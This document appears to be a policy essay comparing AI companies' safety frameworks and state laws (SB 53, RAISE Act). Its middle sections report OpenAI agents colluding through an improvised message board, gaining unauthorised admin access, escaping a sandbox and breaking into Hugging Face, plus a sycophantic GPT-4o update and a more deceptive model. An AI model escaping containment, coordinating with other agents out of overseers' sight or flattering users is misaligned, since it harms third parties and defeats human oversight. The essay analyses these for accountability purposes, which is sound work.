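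Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where stricter rules would have applied. It gave three reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. As an example of the last, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

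*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, also reports the argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive upgrade or a pause. Every threshold with consequences creates this problem. Anthropic addressed it by attaching weaker consequences to crossing a threshold. It could instead have let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed one.

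Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the new version. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still relied on Anthropic judging itself. They thought Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They later became more positive, mainly because they thought the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap made Anthropic more transparent and helped make up for what it had dropped. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep.

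Whether one agrees depends largely on what the old promise achieved. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", rules that would make developers hurry to build safeguards because they could not proceed without them. Anthropic says this worked at ASL-3, where it built better filters for dangerous requests in order to comply. The threat of a pause therefore appears to have had an effect even though no pause took place, and doubts about whether Anthropic would ever have paused do not show that the promise was empty. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect from its public safety goals, but it can miss those without breaking the policy.

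### Changes that followed experience

It is hard to tell whether a company changed a rule because it was close to a threshold or because it had learned something new, since companies learn most about a rule when they first try to apply it. Some amendments, such as the longer testing interval Anthropic adopted in October 2024, have a clearer basis in experience than others. The same revision changed the response to early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. These signs had automatically triggered stronger safeguards under the first policy, but now triggered more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. This change also relaxed the policy, although the same version added a new threshold for automated AI research.

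The four amendments of 2026 had mixed effects. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 had only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about who the reviewers would be.

Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new threshold was harder to cross in one way, because the model had to be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon, and easier in another, because the weapon had to be only comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said that the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. It did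 not say whether any of its models fell on different sides of the two definitions, so readers can't tell whether the change made the rule stricter.

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic redefined it in April and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. If models normally become nine times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would make them 81 times better in a year, an improvement that would normally take two years. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much of that progress is due to AI.

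Suppose human researchers were running out of ideas, so that without AI tools yearly progress would have fallen from ninefold to threefold. If the tools kept it at ninefold, they would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the model would not cross the threshold on this test. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is evidence against that. The argument is sound for that purpose. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must delay a model for safety or commission an outside review of a heavily redacted report, and each narrower definition makes those duties less likely to apply. A model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold under a separate test.

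Also in July, Anthropic stopped promising to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information as its reasons. As a result, fewer people inside the company can check the public version against the original. Anthropic offset this slightly by requiring itself to disclose each redaction in the public version.

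Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly added to its framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Additions are less suspicious than removals because they give the company more to comply with.

### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier statement that it would not release any model above "medium risk". The comparison is inexact because OpenAI had also replaced its old risk ratings with two capability levels, and it can release a model at the High level if the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attributed the update to its own testing, advice from outside experts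 and lessons from the field.

Some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new version, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it came out right before the release of OpenAI's o3 model. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence that OpenAI loosened its rules, because it does not show that o3 would have broken the old ones. A change to outside audits in the same update is better evidence. The old framework promised that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's risk scores, while the new one provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this "weaker but more honest", arguing that OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

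The same critique welcomes the competitor clause. Its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but reasons that the clause obliges the company to say publicly what it is doing and might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Staying more protective than the rival is probably the easiest of the clause's conditions to meet, since OpenAI could cut its safeguards substantially and still have more than a rival with almost none. The condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk matters much more, and OpenAI assesses that itself. Several companies could each conclude that their own contribution to the risk was small while the total risk kept growing.

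The first version of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this exception. The company might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

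Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from more modest safeguards and raises them if rivals do better or if it has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and it could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, though it need not delay a model in the meantime. This changes what an investigator would count as a departure from the policy, because Anthropic no longer has to justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival. Instead, someone else would have to show that Anthropic was obliged to do more because of what a rival had done.

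### Two occasions when OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026. This went against its commercial interest because the label brought stricter requirements before release and during development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The test material might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led exercises, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer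 running it.

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the largest on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, since OpenAI was also reacting to a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two-week pause followed that incident.

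Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported clear improvements over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded from this evidence, without relying on its competitor clause, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk". It planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

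OpenAI applied the threshold and accepted the consequences. But when it adopted the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it worked out much of this in August 2026, when Astra was already in development. It also did not announce beforehand what refusal rate would be good enough, so 91.5% shows progress but does not show that Astra passed. OpenAI has promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to include the new safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to Astra's results as well as to the break-in. Either way, the revision followed new evidence, and the measures OpenAI described were stricter than before.

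Later that month OpenAI went further and dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

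GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example of a standard stopping a release, because the model failed and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But the standard may not have been part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, whereas Astra failed because of how it behaved. OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If Astra failed one of those newer internal requirements, OpenAI could later relax that requirement without amending any published document, and outsiders might never know.

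## Three cases where procedures existed and harm followed

In July 2026, OpenAI had a published safety framework, automated security alerts and staff on call to handle them. Its AI agents still broke into Hugging Face, more than six weeks after people at OpenAI first noticed agents doing things they should not have been able to do. OpenAI has since published a detailed chronology, which makes it possible to examine what the company knew and what its framework required at each step. OpenAI also had procedures in two other cases, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and a decision not to tell the police about a user. Those procedures were product and usage rules, not part of the framework for catastrophic risks.

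### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' protections, as testers usually do. The agents were working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet.

The incident involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to customers but ran here with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the research model "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The difference matters because OpenAI's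 Preparedness Framework mainly covers models the company plans to release.

The test encouraged cheating because no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for answers outside the sandbox. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of them already had the correct answer but carried on for days because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade them, and their scores did not improve.

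### Who knew what, and when

The first signs came during training, before the ExploitGym runs. On May 12, an agent that could not find a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team in its accounts or say whom, if anyone, the team told.

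On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice in the technical report it published on August 26. The responders already knew that the agents were acting outside their assigned tasks, but the alert may have seemed like a side effect of the test, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The responders apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before.

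The service went down late on July 4 because the agents were using it so heavily. Responders investigated on July 5, and this time they found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. They also told the vendor about the flaw the agents had used.

This was a quick and sensible way to repair a compromised server. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. The June 27 responders had known about the board for eight days, and the internal team had seen activity on it in May. The leaders treated the incident as a server break-in, when it was also evidence that a model was working against its restrictions.

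On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed login details to get into accounts on a few other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

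Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected; it did not yet suspect its own agents. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a group of machines. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

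OpenAI went public about a day after it discovered the connection, but ten days after the break-in began. It was also partly lucky, because the July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

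OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August, in which models check other models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Before July, OpenAI already used such monitors on many large training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by August studied the incident closely and knew what to look for.

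### Which commitments applied to an internal model

The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, a category that excludes the research model. It also covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and OpenAI can bring a model under the framework during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Investigators would therefore first ask whether the group ever made a decision about this model, since OpenAI does not mention one in its accounts of the incident.

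OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cybersecurity, so the requirements for High models applied to at least one of the two models.

| Commitment in the Preparedness Framework | Did it apply? | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls at the High standard during development | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; for the research model if it was covered and at least High | Controls existed, but OpenAI concluded that several needed strengthening |
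| Safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model | Only if the test runs count as such a deployment | The usual production safeguards and the reasoning monitors did not run on these tests |
| Review of safeguards after "reasonable evidence" that they are not working | Arguably, for any covered model | Staff saw warning signs in May, June and July, and made repairs after July 5 |
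| Halt to development of a Critical cyber model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Only if the research model was Critical | OpenAI has not published a rating for it |

The security controls include layered defences, isolation of workloads, access limited to what each job needs, and on-call staff who "respond to security incidents rapidly". OpenAI had some version of most of these. However, many research workloads shared one credential for the internal service, which is hard to reconcile with limiting access. OpenAI could reply that this rule was written mainly for employees. It also stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws, which routine software updates would not have fixed. But Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts argue basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told the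 reporters that the cause was partly insufficient controls and partly that OpenAI's models had improved faster than it expected.

The second commitment depends on the phrase "large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI does not define. If scale means the number of users, the deployment was small, because few employees used the research model. But the danger from a misaligned model depends more on how many copies are running and what they can access than on how many people use it. By that measure, the rule should cover a test in which many agents run at once, for long periods and with reduced safeguards.

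The third commitment is probably the best basis for alleging a breach. OpenAI promises in the framework that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". The agents' internet access in May and the administrator access that responders found on July 5 were both evidence that the sandbox was not working. OpenAI could say that it complied by investigating and making repairs before the restart, or that the clause covers the safeguards it has documented for a particular deployment, not the containment of a test environment. The minutes of any review held between July 5 and July 7 would help settle this.

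Some outsiders thought the strictest rule applied. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which gives this view some support, because one route to the Critical threshold is carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets with only a general goal. But the threshold describes what a model can do, whereas at Hugging Face many agents pooled their work over several days and began with login details that other people had left exposed. OpenAI was also running the test to find out how capable its models were, so it could not have been expected to know on the first day. That excuse is weaker for the restart on July 7, because by then the agents had already taken over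 an internal service.

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal document, may apply more directly. It covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, and it counts evading a developer's controls as a form of loss of control. It also refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff decide whether an event is a safety incident and which teams they must notify. An investigator should ask for that plan early, because it would show whether the team in May and the responders in June broke a rule about telling others or had no such rule to follow.

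OpenAI has published no finding on whether it complied with either framework. In July it promised to review the incident with the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". It later wrote that its investigation and repairs had been subject to review through its governance processes, but its report on the incident contains no conclusion about compliance. Outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research examined how the models behaved. California sued over the incident in November, and no court has yet ruled on its allegations.

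### Which of the five findings fits

The best-supported finding is that no rule covered the most important decisions. Apart from its general security controls, the Preparedness Framework has no section on how to contain a test of dangerous capabilities. It requires staff to be on call but does not say which kinds of model behaviour oblige them to stop a run, or who may restart one. OpenAI's list of repairs supports this finding. The company is defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It also concedes that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may help explain why responders treated the events of July 5 as only a security problem.

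Other findings fit parts of the case. The rule on misalignment safeguards was too weak if it did not cover these tests, and it was too vague for outsiders to tell whether it did. OpenAI may also have broken a rule, most likely the one about reviewing safeguards, and internal records could still show this. The least plausible finding is that OpenAI had accepted the incident as a residual risk, because it wrote that "this incident should never have occurred".

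OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. The six further incidents it disclosed in September make this explanation less convincing. In one, an incident that may overlap with the events of May, models in supposedly separate training environments swapped requests and answers through the same internal service. In others, models uploaded files to public websites without asking, or searched the internet for leaked credentials. The earliest dated from October 2025. None was as serious as the break-in, but several were near misses of a similar kind. It would help to know when OpenAI learned of each one. If staff knew at the time, the company failed to act on a pattern of warnings, but if it found them only by searching old records after July,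 its main failing was not looking for them earlier.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume. By July 25, it had ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which suggests that it had lacked a complete list of what was running. Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release.

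The change most relevant to June 27 is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alerts come from reasoning monitors, which must now run on all reinforcement learning training and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system pages safety, security and research staff about the most severe ones. The responders on June 27 had found a real cause for the alert but decided that it did not justify stopping. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. The rule is only an expectation placed on staff, and in August OpenAI was still building the tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

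This helps less with what happened in May, when people noticed the problem without any alarm. OpenAI says it is also writing a procedure for handling employees' concerns, with clearer rules about who must be told. Its success will depend on whether researchers who see something odd in a training run recognise it as an incident.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach, "one that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This is close to an admission that the framework was no longer adequate, though not that it had been inadequate in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had Astra in mind and told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. It adds that most of the framework dates back to 2023. The latest version, from April 2025, was 15 months old at the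 time of the incident. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to changes, so the date alone does not show that OpenAI missed one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

In September, OpenAI set out how it would disclose future incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer, and legal or security duties can delay any disclosure. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The break-in at Hugging Face involved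 other companies, so it would probably have counted as complex, and neither target would have applied.

Later that month, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. If a safety case had been required on July 7, someone would have had to write down why the sandbox would now hold before restarting the tests, and a reviewer could have asked why the agents had attacked it.

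OpenAI's November account of its risk management, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides safeguards into three stages (research, internal deployment and public release) and has a separate section on incident response and disclosure. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It also reports that, for research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. In July, agents were on the internet for more than eleven days before OpenAI began to contain them. Most of that delay came before anyone decided to stop them, so the automatic stop is likely to matter more than the 35-second cutoff.

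### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

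Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked it for safety problems and gave it to a small share of users to see whether they preferred it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, but no launch test measured whether the model followed it.

The automated tests looked good and users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the figures more weight than the testers' impressions and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy in particular, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun using ChatGPT users' ratings as an extra training signal, which it thought had contributed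 to the behaviour.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky conduct. It is unclear how many people the update hurt in the few days it was available, and not every later complaint about GPT-4o can be attributed to this version.

OpenAI said its revised process would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the figures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an optional trial phase in which users could comment before a launch.

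The Preparedness Framework barely applied here. Its second version, which OpenAI had published ten days earlier, leaves persuasion and users' emotional well-being to other policies, and it covers minor updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A reviewer could therefore have found OpenAI fully compliant with its framework on the day it withdrew the model.

OpenAI seems to have followed the procedure in its product rules, but the procedure was too weak. It lacked a specific test, and it gave the experts' doubts too little weight when the figures were good. People had also noticed something wrong before the harm at Hugging Face, and again nobody was obliged to act on it. OpenAI's 2025 promise to take such warnings more seriously applied to product launches, so it would not have covered a research model that the company never planned to launch.

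### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about violence, but it had not told the police.

OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its models to further violence, and the company can ban users who do. Its threshold for contacting the police was higher and required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

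The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees had discussed the account, and that some of them wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting, banned the account, and contacted the police only after the attack. The company has defended its high threshold, saying that reporting too many people would invade users' privacy and could distress young people and their families.

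Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria so that it could refer a user to the police even if the user had not named a target, a method or a time. It had also arranged for mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, and it promised the Canadian police a direct contact. It said it would have referred the attacker's first account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, which it discovered only after the police had named the attacker. It promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

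OpenAI designed both of its frameworks for much larger disasters than this one, and both focus on what a model makes possible. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had to decide what to do with information about a user, and a better capability test would not have helped with that decision.

If OpenAI's account is right, it followed its rule and the rule was too weak. If the employees disagreed about whether the conversations showed an imminent risk, the rule was also vague, and a different group might have called the police under the same rule. If they agreed that the threshold was not met but thought OpenAI should call anyway, the rule was clear and they were objecting to the threshold. Notes from the discussion would show which it was.

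OpenAI could argue instead that this was a residual risk it had accepted, since any threshold short of reporting everyone will miss some people who go on to kill. To support that, it would need a pre-attack record showing how it had weighed missed cases against needless reports. Its decision to change the threshold within weeks weakens this argument, although a company under public pressure might also loosen a reasonable rule.

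A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned. This affects how much of the harm one can trace to OpenAI's decision, but not whether the threshold was sensible in June 2025.

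## The view that a company should be judged by its published framework

One view of accountability is that a company should be judged only on whether it followed its published framework. This is meant to keep hindsight out of the judgement, since almost anyone can say after a disaster what the company should have done. Under this view, a company that followed its framework may need a better one, but nobody should blame it for the harm. California has turned much of this view into law.

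### The case for holding a company to its own words

The first argument is that a company has fair warning of rules it wrote itself. It cannot complain that it did not know them, or that an official who had never trained a model imposed a requirement it could not meet. When it chose its thresholds and safeguards, it knew more than any regulator about what its models could do and what the safeguards would cost.

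Outsiders can also use ordinary evidence, such as test logs, dates and signatures, to check whether a company followed its framework. Two people who disagree about whether AI could help cause a pandemic can still agree that a company skipped a test it promised to run. This matters because attorneys general and judges are rarely experts on AI, and the experts disagree.

If criminals misuse a model in a way that no researcher had thought of, a jury that knows the outcome will tend to find the danger obvious. A standard written before the event protects the company from that hindsight. It also protects the public, because the company cannot argue afterwards for a lower standard on the grounds that its competitors were no more careful.

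Finally, companies gain from their promises because customers and employees trust them more, and legislators may decide that stricter rules can wait. A company that keeps those benefits while ignoring the promise has misled people, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey says one advantage of mandated transparency is that it holds developers to their safety commitments.

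### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its full duties apply to companies that had over $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power does not count as a frontier model under the law, however capable it is.

The central duty is to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

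- using national, international and industry standards
- setting and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
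- making sure that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

The law does not set a level of safety for any of these topics. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to say only "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. So a company could apparently deal with the fifth topic by writing that it uses no third parties, but it would break the law if it promised to use them and then did not.

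A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good, so a company can lawfully weaken a rule if it does so openly. But a change made after a breach presumably would not excuse the breach, since the company had to comply with the version in force at the time.

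The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under the framework. Outsiders can compare this report with the framework, which is how the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose. For models used internally, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

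The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

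KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, partly because the law excludes the kind of test it was running. That reason is open to challenge, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Even if the exclusion did not apply, California would have had to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that the incident demonstrated a higher risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A company that loses control of its agents can therefore have a reasonable argument that it need not tell the state, even when those agents break into another business.

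SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework might not be liable for misleading the public but still be liable for breaking the framework.

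The penalty for each of these violations depends on its severity, up to a maximum of $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a safeguard left switched off for 100 days might count as one violation or 100.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed contractors from this protection, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. As a result, California requires companies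 to keep their promises, but nobody has the regular job of checking whether they do.

### How New York's law compares

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation now costs a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

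The remaining differences are mostly in New York's favour. They appear in the amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and in the current section on frameworks in the state's code, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
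| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
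| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office makes rules and keeps a register of developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | None in the Act itself |

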